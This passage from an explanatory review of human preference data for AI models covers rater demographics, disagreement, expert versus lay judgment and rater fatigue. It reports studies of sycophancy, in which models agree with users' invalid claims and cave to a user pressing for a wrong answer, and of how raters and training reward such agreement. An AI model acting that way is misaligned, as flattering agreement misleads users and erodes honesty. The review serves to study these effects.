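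HUMAINE has since compared newer models using a far larger sample than PRISM's, drawn from the US and UK. PRISM still covers many more countries, although all its participants spoke English.

### Why the choice of answers matters

The Community Alignment dataset extended this work to five languages. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each comparison offered four answers, and 66% of the comparisons were in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can use the dataset to measure how far people disagree about the same answers.

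Before collecting the dataset, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples in the same five countries. Participants saw everyday requests, such as asking for help talking to one's mother, and chose among four answers. One was a model's default answer, and the other three reflected different values, for instance traditional, secular or a balance of the two.

The spread of preferences was similar in all five countries and wide within each. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked alike because the requests were ordinary and not political. But their main analysis left out cases in which people chose the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, with Italians, the French and Brazilians in between. Participants in most countries read translations, so language as well as values could explain these differences.

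Groups of raters with different preferences could appear to agree if a study offers them nearly identical answers. When Zhang and colleagues generated four answers independently from the same model, only 15% of the sets, on average across models, included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model for all four answers at once, with diverse values, raised this to 60%, and they used this method for Community Alignment.

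All the answers in Community Alignment come from one model, Llama-3.3-70B, so it can't replace HUMAINE or PRISM for ranking models. But it has more comparisons per person than PRISM, with a median of 67 against 19.

Older people were hard to recruit. Many raters over 55 struggled with the rating software and needed help by video call, and their work was often late or incomplete. Ordinary recruitment may therefore miss many people in the age group whose preferences in HUMAINE differed most from those of young adults. Weighting can give the remaining older raters more influence, but it can't recover the preferences of those who gave up.

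### What group labels predict about individuals

Some researchers conclude from such results that developers should pay close attention to raters' demographics. Others point out that a group's average is weak evidence about any one member. Inferring an individual's behaviour from the group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group labels help predict how a particular person will rate a text. They used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model learned from each person's other ratings. A second version also learned from the person's gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same structure as the second, but with people assigned at random to groups of the same sizes.

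The table gives the results for gender, using a score from 0 to 100 that counts success on toxic and non-toxic labels equally.

| Raters | Own ratings only | Plus real gender | Plus random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| **Women** | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |

Real groups helped no more than random ones, and the results were similar for the other three traits. The same kind of shuffle would show how far HUMAINE's rankings move between random groups.

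The groups may still have rated comments differently. The basic model already had about 20 ratings from each person, which reveal much of what a group label might suggest, along with habits that no label captures. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can be a starting point when nothing else is known about someone. They tested one trait at a time on a broad mix of comments, and expect group labels to help more when the comments are about those groups.

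The ratings of the conversation about the lynching tree show that two groups can differ clearly even when a rater's group is a poor predictor of that rater's answer. Suppose someone has to guess whether each rater called the conversation unsafe, and always picks the answer most likely to be right.

| | Black and White raters (48 people) | Women and men (104 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Called it unsafe** | 70% and 36% | 61% and 55% |
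| **Wrong guesses without knowing the group** | 48% | 41% |
| **Wrong guesses knowing the group** | 33% | 41% |

Knowing a rater's race helps in guessing whether they called the conversation unsafe, but a third of the guesses are still wrong, even though the gap between racial groups was unusually large in this conversation. Gender does not improve the guesses, because most women and most men called the conversation unsafe.

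The racial gap still matters when a panel decides the label by majority vote. If raters responded like these, an all-White panel would judge the conversation safe enough to pass, and an all-Black panel would call it unsafe. In a mixed panel, the label would switch to unsafe once Black raters made up more than about 41%. Demographic groups can therefore help decide whom to recruit, before anyone has rated anything. Once people have supplied a few dozen ratings, those ratings predict their next ones better than their group does.

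In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, preferences varied so much within each country that nationality would be a poor guide to the values a person wanted in an answer. But the US and India differed enough in how often people chose the default answer to change its average popularity a great deal.

### Disagreement as error or information

Developers have traditionally treated disagreement between raters as a sign of poor data, with good reason. Some raters don't read what they are judging. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters, about 15% of their panel, including some who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Ghafouri and colleagues found that other raters invent opinions on the spot. Some questions also have right answers, such as whether a chatbot repeated a demonstrably false claim.

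The design of a rating task can magnify mistakes. DICES treated a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if they answered "yes" to any of the 16 safety questions. If a careless rater wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of questions at random, they would mark 28% of harmless conversations unsafe. A group with a few more careless raters could then seem stricter about safety.

But carelessness alone would not explain why disagreement correlates with raters' experience. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters were more sensitive to the mention of lynching because of the history of racist violence against Black Americans. Some of the other raters may have missed the reference. If so, the raters who called the conversation safe were wrong, and a majority vote among them would have made their mistake the official label.

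Other disagreements have no right answer. Reasonable people can differ over whether a frightened manager should confide in the team. A majority vote records a 6–4 split in the same way as a unanimous verdict. Models already show less variety than people do. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that when raters were evenly divided over a dilemma, a typical model still gave the same advice more than 90% of the time. They don't argue that a model should copy the public's split, but a developer can't consider whether it should without a record of that split.

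Removing unreliable raters can also remove people who sincerely disagree. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign, but they checked those raters by hand before excluding anyone. An automatic rule would tend to remove people with unusual but sincere views. Quality checks can also change the make-up of a panel. Those in DICES removed 6 of 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters, although with such small numbers this could be chance.

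Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error. One way is to show raters some of the same conversations again a few weeks later. If raters match their own earlier answers 85% of the time but match each other only 65% of the time, much of their disagreement reflects lasting differences. If both figures are 65%, it probably doesn't. Raters' written reasons also help, and Community Alignment includes them for 44% of its comparisons. A reason can show whether someone who called the lynching conversation safe understood the reference and judged it harmless, or missed it.

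## Preference datasets: which raters reward agreement with the user

Most raters, despite their differences, might prefer answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, reported early evidence of this from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference ratings that Anthropic collected. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from its helpfulness ratings and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer when the other features were equal.

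Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. The measure did not separate true beliefs from false ones. Agreeing with a user who says that the Earth orbits the Sun is correct, so a preference for matching answers is not necessarily a preference for flattery.

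In a second test by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers chose between two answers for each of 266 misconceptions, one that agreed with the mistake and one that explained why it was wrong. The agreeing answers were unusually convincing, because the researchers had generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Since they were judging someone else's mistake, their errors probably came more from not knowing the right answer than from liking flattery.

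### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the user was right, to separate sycophancy, which they call inappropriate agreement, from justified agreement. They applied this test to HH-RLHF, Arena votes and Community Alignment, the five-country dataset.

An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the answers. It picked out the claims in each user's message and labelled them, for example as valid, invalid or contested. It then placed each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from a strong challenge to an explicit endorsement. In a check on 299 examples, the grading method matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time. In every mismatch, the method flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not, so it may somewhat overstate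 how common such agreement is.

The main result is a margin, which is the percentage of pairs in which raters prefer the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they prefer the less agreeable one. If raters prefer the more agreeable answer in 35 of 100 pairs and the less agreeable one in 25, and the two answers are equally agreeable in the other 40, the margin is 10 points. The table gives the real figures, and its last column is calculated from them with the ties left out.

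| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable answer preferred, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HH-RLHF** | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| **Chatbot Arena** | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| **Community Alignment** | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Raters in the first two datasets had the same modest preference for agreement when the two answers differed in how much they agreed with the user. HH-RLHF has the larger margin only because fewer of its pairs were ties. Ties also shrink the margin in Community Alignment, but its raters were close to indifferent even with ties excluded.

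When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the grading with two other AI models, all the margins stayed positive and Community Alignment's stayed the smallest. But the models often disagreed about which of two answers was more agreeable, with a kappa of 0.29 to 0.41. With one of them, Arena's margin was also larger than HH-RLHF's.

### When raters reward agreement

The margins varied with what the user had claimed.

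| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid, factual** | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| **Valid, about the user's own actions or work** | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| **Contested, moral or interpersonal** | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| **Invalid, moral or interpersonal** | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. In the most worrying case, where users' moral claims were invalid, Arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while raters in Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way. One of the study's examples of a moral or interpersonal message comes from a tenant who plans to ruin a negligent landlord's ratings with fake accounts.

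That contrast could be partly chance. The researchers report every category with more than 100 comparisons, and if this one had just over 100, the margin of error on the 26-point difference would be about 20 points.

Across all types of claim, raters showed only a slight preference for inappropriate agreement. It appeared more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters more clearly disliked the opposite fault, challenging a user who is right. When only one of two answers in Arena did this, voters preferred the other 74% of the time. When only one contained inappropriate agreement, they preferred that answer 55% of the time. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be annoyance at needless correction.

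Raters may also reward a gentle manner. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional support and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Most of the preferences came from people, but those for 99 requests came from GPT-4.

### Defensive users and high stakes

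Bhattacharjee and colleagues also graded how open each user seemed to criticism. They rated openness as low if the message was defensive, asked for validation or treated the matter as settled, and high if it invited criticism. They rated stakes as high if a wrong answer could seriously harm, for instance, someone's health or savings.

| Margin for | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
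|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid claims, low openness** | +19.3 | +21.8 | +8.6 |
| **Valid claims, high openness** | +13.9 | +13.4 | +3.2 |
| **Invalid claims, high openness** | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |
| **All claims, low stakes** | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| **All claims, high stakes** | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Raters generally favoured agreement more when the user was defensive. The researchers measured openness as a property of each message, not as a trait of the rater. But in Arena the person who writes a message also votes on the answers, so a defensive message is a clue to the voter's attitude at that moment. It doesn't show whether some people are always defensive or whether certain subjects make most people defensive. Arena voters who were wrong but invited criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, so people who are wrong do not always want agreement.

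Higher stakes had opposite effects in the two older datasets. The margin roughly doubled in Arena and almost disappeared in HH-RLHF. If raters everywhere became more careful as the possible harm grew, the margin should have fallen in both.

### Why the datasets differ

The raters differed greatly between datasets. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic chose which crowdworkers to keep mainly by how well they wrote. At one stage about 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, so the habits of a few people could have shaped the result (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Arena's voters were self-selected, and they had cast more than 240,000 votes by the time Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) published the first full description of the site in *Chatbot Arena*. Community Alignment's raters were paid workers who went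 through training and attention tests.

The instructions differed too. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest answers. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Arena gives its voters four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad, and lets each voter decide what "better" means. The instruction about honesty might explain why HH-RLHF's workers gave less credit than Arena's voters for agreeing with invalid moral claims, but differences between the two groups of people might also explain it.

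A third difference is in the answers being rated. Community Alignment used answers from a single model, which helps explain its many ties. In Arena, if the better of two models also tends to agree with the user more, voters who care only about quality will seem to reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues tried to adjust for other qualities of the answers, including truthfulness, but the margins in the Meta study are not adjusted for them.

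Language is a less likely explanation. HH-RLHF and Arena are effectively English-only in this analysis, while most of Community Alignment is not. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept only the English part of Community Alignment, its margin fell to +0.7, even further from those of the other two datasets. Among Community Alignment's US raters, the margin for invalid factual claims was +10.1, but that figure is based on only about 125 choices.

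Because the raters, instructions, prompts and answers all differ, the comparison cannot show that Arena's voters like flattery more than other people do. To isolate the effect of the raters, a researcher would have to show different groups the same pairs of answers with the same instructions. In each pair, one answer would agree with the user and the other would disagree, and the two would match in length and tone. The user would be right in half of the pairs. If one group chose the agreeing answer 59% of the time and the other 52%, as in the first table, about 800 independent ratings from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

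The Community Alignment dataset includes prompts that at least ten people judged, and it records who made each choice. Researchers could use these prompts to find out whether the same raters repeatedly pick the most agreeable answer, and whether those raters share an age group or a country. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not analyse the dataset this way. Researchers cannot do this with the public version of HH-RLHF, because it does not record which worker made each choice.

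### People who wrote their own prompts

The overall margins fit the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. Arena's voters write their own prompts. So did HH-RLHF's workers, although the Meta study describes them as choosing "as if they had written the requests". Community Alignment has the smallest margin, and only some of its conversations began with a prompt that the rater wrote. The researchers supplied the first prompt in the others, but raters wrote all the later messages.

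The results for invalid moral claims fit less well, because people rated answers to their own prompts in both datasets, yet the margin was +3.4 in HH-RLHF and +23.4 in Arena. One possible reason is that HH-RLHF's paid workers had to think up requests and may not have believed what they wrote, while Arena visitors may have been describing real quarrels. If so, whether raters held the mistaken belief would matter more than whether they wrote the prompt.

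Community Alignment allows a better test, because the same people rated answers to their own opening prompts and to prompts they had not written. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this difference matters, since participants in their separate survey judged answers to other people's prompts and might have used different criteria for their own. Comparing ratings across the two kinds of prompt would hold the raters constant, though the topics could still differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead divided the dataset by language and country.

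### Sycophancy without biased raters

A model may be sycophantic for reasons other than its raters' liking for flattery. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in a version of Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed. Reinforcement learning then increased some forms of it. But two of the forms they measured became less common when the researchers instead used the model's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers.

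Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other possible sources. They trained a small Llama model with an AI judge in place of human raters. The judge's written criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony in some runs and their opposites in others. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first set of runs and 36.9% in the second. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often.

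The second source was personal information. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of an invented user just before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. No rater was involved at that stage, so changing the rater pool would not directly remove this effect.

### Raters' own opinions

None of the three datasets records raters' own opinions on the claims they judged. Experiments that ask people for their opinions before they rate give better evidence of whether those opinions affect ratings.

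In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policies with a chatbot: stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants stated their opinions, then talked to one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, another to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

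Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version, even though it was more reliable. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The ordinary version was also already agreeable, siding with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark, so additional flattery may have had little effect.

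In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that making a chatbot more sycophantic can lower its ratings. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and said beforehand which way they were leaning. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported that leaning. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. Participants rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

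This seems to conflict with the experiment in which 54.6% of people most wanted to keep talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The topic may explain the difference, since those people were discussing their personal lives, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were mostly making economic decisions. Someone choosing an investment has more use for opposing arguments than someone looking for sympathy.

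Conlon and Schwardmann also found that talking to a chatbot generally brought people with opposite leanings closer together, and more so for those who used AI at least weekly. Frequent users were therefore no easier to push further in the direction they already favoured. This result concerns people's decisions, so it does not show whether frequent users rate flattering answers more highly.

These experiments show how people rate a chatbot that supports or challenges their own views, but a paid rater often judges an answer written for someone else. A researcher could test whether raters favour agreement with that user or with themselves by asking for their views on the four-day week, then having them compare answers for and against it, first for a user who supports it and then for one who opposes it. A rater who prefers the agreeing answer both times is rewarding agreement with the user. If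 a rater who supports the four-day week prefers the answer in favour of it both times, she is probably rewarding her own opinion. Running the test on several political issues would also show whether supporters of one party reward either kind of agreement more than supporters of another.

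## Expert and lay raters compared on the same outputs

Experts should be less likely than the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' test to choose an answer that repeats a misconception. They may also have different tastes from the public, which would change a model's scores even when neither group is wrong.

### Trained writers and general readers

Expert and general readers reached opposite verdicts when they compared writing by people and AI models. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers trained in leading US creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Each reader compared two excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood. One of the trained writers wrote one excerpt and an AI model wrote the other, but readers did not know which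 was which.

At first the models worked only from instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of individual authors. The table shows how often the AI excerpt won. The figures for the prompted models were derived from the study's odds ratios.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompted AI, better writing** | 27% | 57% |
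| **Prompted AI, closer to the author's style** | 29% | 51% |
| **Fine-tuned AI, better writing** | 58% | 70% |
| **Fine-tuned AI, closer to the author's style** | 74% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, a panel of trained writers would have rated the human excerpts better written, and a panel of general readers would have chosen the AI's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's excerpts, general readers by a wider margin.

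The trained writers also agreed with each other far more about which excerpt was better written. Their kappa was 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 among general readers. The general readers leaned towards AI writing as a group but disagreed about individual excerpts. Random clicking could also produce kappas that low, but it would have given the fine-tuned model half of the wins, not 70%.

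The trained writers had also written the human excerpts, so they were not neutral judges. They never judged their own work, but similar training may have given them similar tastes and led them to favour each other's writing. Such a bias can't explain why they came to prefer the AI's writing after the model was fine-tuned.

### Two consistent panels with unrelated scores

SummEval, a 2021 dataset, contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles by 16 computer systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each summary for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the facts in the article.

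*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found almost no correlation between the two panels' average scores (0.01 to 0.07). The crowdworkers were not scoring at random, though, because each one's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four.

The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on which quality they were judging. For the crowdworkers it accounted for about 1%, no more than chance would produce. Only the experts could therefore rank the systems. The crowdworkers' scores depended more on which news story was summarized, so they may partly have been rating the story itself. A developer who checked only whether the crowdworkers agreed with each other would have missed the problem.

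Whether the raters are experts or lay people also matters when developers test an AI judge by comparing its scores with people's. The largest model that Narayanan tested had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, so a report that it "agrees with humans" would need to specify which group.

Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts scored the summaries twice, and saw one another's first scores before the second round. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. Much of their agreement therefore came from the procedure, which may also explain part of the gap between the panels.

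### Medical answers and emotional support

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three models' answers to 30 health questions from Reddit. The physicians rated the models clearly differently and scored ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right urgency. The laypeople rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them. Agreement among the physicians was moderate.

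This is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than it appears, because the physicians and laypeople answered different questions. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated how clear, trustworthy and easy to act on the answers were. Three answers can be equally clear but differ in accuracy. The researchers also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its completeness scores.

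In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) gave two raters with clinical training and 94 US adults essentially the same checklist. Both groups rated GPT-5.6's replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. The model wrote as a friend, as a therapist or with no assigned role. The raters looked for three kinds of behaviour: soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's view of what happened and who was to blame. Endorsement resembles sycophancy, although it can be justified when the user has been wronged.

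In 30 cases, both experts found a particular form of endorsement in a reply. A majority of the lay raters noticed it in 18 of them (60%, with a margin of error of about 17 points). When both experts marked it absent, the lay majority did too 86% of the time. The 30 cases exclude any that split the experts, so they were probably the clearer ones, and lay raters might miss even more of the rest.

The lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). In the larger set these replies came from, the friend endorsed users' views more and offered fewer alternatives than the therapist. A developer relying on the helpfulness ratings would therefore have missed this difference. The experts did not rate helpfulness, so the study can't show whether they would have ranked the replies differently.

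Experts don't always judge better than lay raters how a reply feels to the person who receives it. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts and a group of crowdworkers judge 200 conversations in which one person offered another support. The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one dataset, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding in 48% of the conversations where the experts found it dismissive.

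Some of the people who had received support also rated how understood or cared for they felt. On six of nine questions, the crowdworkers' ratings were closer to the recipients' than the experts' were (a median kappa of 0.33, against 0.11 for the experts). Kumar and colleagues caution that crowdworkers and recipients may have agreed only because both rated generously. Even so, an expert can be right that a reply breaks the rules of good listening and still misjudge how it made someone feel.

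### Checking content and resisting confident wording

A common explanation for these differences is that experts check what an answer claims, while laypeople go by how it sounds. *Style Over Substance* (2023) supports the part about experts, who found factual errors more reliably than crowdworkers did, though they missed some. The crowdworkers gave almost the same accuracy score to short correct answers and to short answers with several major factual errors. The Elo scores were 963 and 955, which means the correct answer would win about 51% of comparisons.

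In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of confident wording. They told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers.

Caution had the opposite effect on the crowdworkers, who reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), although this may be because better answers sounded more assertive.

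The "experts" in this comparison were the researchers, who knew what they were testing and checked the answers carefully. The result shows that careful checking finds errors crowdworkers miss, but not that a physician would be harder to impress with a confidently worded medical error. The later comparisons described here don't settle that question, because none of them both varied assertiveness and gave the answers to specialists and laypeople.

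### Length, fluency and style

The idea that experts care less than laypeople about length has weaker support. In *Style Over Substance*, experts judging helpfulness preferred longer answers more strongly than crowdworkers did. The experts may have noticed useful details that the crowdworkers overlooked, or they may have had the bias toward longer answers that people usually attribute to laypeople.

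Length does not explain the crowdworkers' scores in SummEval either, since its correlation with them was between −0.01 and 0.09. It also does not explain why the experts scored some systems higher than others. When Narayanan adjusted for length, the share of variation in the experts' scores explained by differences between systems fell only from 26.5% to 26.1%.

The best evidence on fluency comes from people's reasons for preferring one piece of writing to another. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the explanations of the trained writers and of 131 lay judges. Both groups judged style, but they valued different aspects of it. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that an excerpt was easier to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

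People's stated reasons for their choices are not always the real ones. The larger writing study offers a separate check, because the researchers also ran each excerpt through software that detects AI writing. Before fine-tuning, trained writers were much less likely to choose an excerpt that the software identified as AI-generated, while general readers hardly penalised such excerpts. Features of the writing, especially the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of this effect among the trained writers, so most of their dislike of AI writing must have other causes.

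Experts can also miss simple faults. Both groups in *Style Over Substance* had trouble recognising spelling and grammar mistakes.

### Experts who disagree with each other

Specialists often disagree even in their own field. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked 10 AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of that discussion.

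Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, based on 65 comparisons.

For the final test of AI judges, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time.

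The 77% agreement rate comes from pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference, so it overstates how often researchers would agree about two proposals picked at random. It is based on 85 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 9 points. Without a lay group for comparison, it also can't show how much expertise contributed to the agreement.

Recordings of the discussions show that some disagreements came from mistakes. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. They had about 10 minutes per proposal, including discussion. More time might have prevented some misreadings, but it would not have resolved their differences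 over what makes research worth doing.

Experts on other panels have also often disagreed with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts who compared the same pair of AI-written research reports agreed 58% of the time, though the study used only 10 pairs. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored a model's advice to managers, and the average correlation between two experts' scores was only 0.16.

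Agreement was lower still in a September 2026 study of fiction, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* Seven students of English and psychology, who had some relevant training but were not professional critics, each compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories. In each pair, one story came from a "reasoning" model, which works through a task before answering, and the other from a different model. Alpha for overall preference was 0.04, and any two readers chose the same story 52% of the time. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 37% of pairs and another in 80%.

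Some of this disagreement may reflect hurried reading. Two stories together came to about 1,000 words, yet the fastest reader typically took 108 seconds to read both and answer six questions. The students also had to choose a winner even when they had no preference. However, removing any one reader changed the overall result by only 2 to 4 points, so no single careless reader was responsible for it.

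### Checkable questions and matters of taste

Experts might agree more when a question has an answer they can check. SummEval is a good test of this because the same people scored the same summaries on four qualities. The table shows the correlation between one rater's scores and the average scores of the rest of their panel.

| | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency with the article** | 0.93 | 0.63 |
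| **Fluency** | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| **Coherence** | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| **Relevance** | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The experts agreed most about whether a summary matched the facts in the article, which they could check by reading it, and least about whether the summary had picked out what was important. The crowdworkers agreed roughly equally on all four qualities, perhaps partly because they tended to give a summary similar scores on all of them, although the experts did this to some extent too.

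The experts' second round may have exaggerated the pattern. A rater who saw a colleague's low score for consistency could return to the article and find the error, but had no similar way to settle a disagreement about relevance.

Raters can disagree even when a question has a correct answer, because finding it may take research. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed less about whether a model had made a factual error (0.64 on a measure similar to kappa) than about whether it had refused to answer (0.94), which is obvious from the text.

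Raters can also agree closely on questions without a strictly correct answer if the evidence is easy to see. Kumar and colleagues' experts had a median kappa of 0.76 on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's feelings, for instance by asking about them, but 0.29 on whether it communicated understanding. The two experts in Chi and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement. Individual lay raters agreed less on both, with 0.29 for soothing and 0.08 for endorsement on a related measure.

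Experts sometimes agree about taste. The trained writers' kappa for choosing the better-written excerpt was 0.67, higher than the clinical raters' figure for endorsement, although the comparison is rough because the tasks are so different.

Raters also agree more when the outputs differ more in quality. The scale that the students used to judge fiction had produced an alpha of about 0.72 in earlier research, where the stories differed more in quality. In TASTE, when the two proposals answered different questions, researchers' confident preferences matched other researchers' scores 64% of the time. This rose to 79% among pairs that the confident researcher had scored at least 2 points apart.

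Low agreement among experts can mean that the question is vague, that the experts value different things, or that the outputs are about equally good. A developer could narrow this down by adding pairs in which one output is known to be much worse, such as a story with its scenes out of order. If experts agree on those pairs but not on the others, they can probably apply the standard, and the other outputs are either close in quality or better in different ways. If they disagree on those pairs too, the problem is more likely to be a vague question or careless rating.

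## Fatigue and working conditions during annotation

A rater who can apply a standard well may still apply it inconsistently over the course of a day. Someone with unusual views will probably give the same unusual answers at any time, so a developer can find that person by comparing raters. To find out whether fatigue or distress changes ratings, a developer has to compare the same person's judgments at different times.

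Agreement between raters may not reveal the problem. Suppose raters compare agreeable answers with plain ones, and the agreeable answer appears on the left half the time. Early in a shift, each rater picks the agreeable answer 60% of the time, so two raters agree on 52% of pairs and their kappa is 0.04. After hours of distressing material, each rater picks it 90% of the time, so agreement rises to 82% and kappa to 0.64. A developer who watched only kappa would think the ratings had improved.

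### A hypothesis about distressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that something like this may happen in preference rating, but they have not yet tested the hypothesis. They call a sustained, systematic change in a rater's condition during the work a "rater state shift". It becomes a "rater state confound" if the recorded choice reflects that condition instead of a stable judgment of the answers. An exhausted rater who makes the same choices as before has had a shift without a confound. If many raters share confounds that move the overall ratings, the result is "correlated rater state bias", which also reduces the effective number of ratings.

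Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and put off practical advice.

| Prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|
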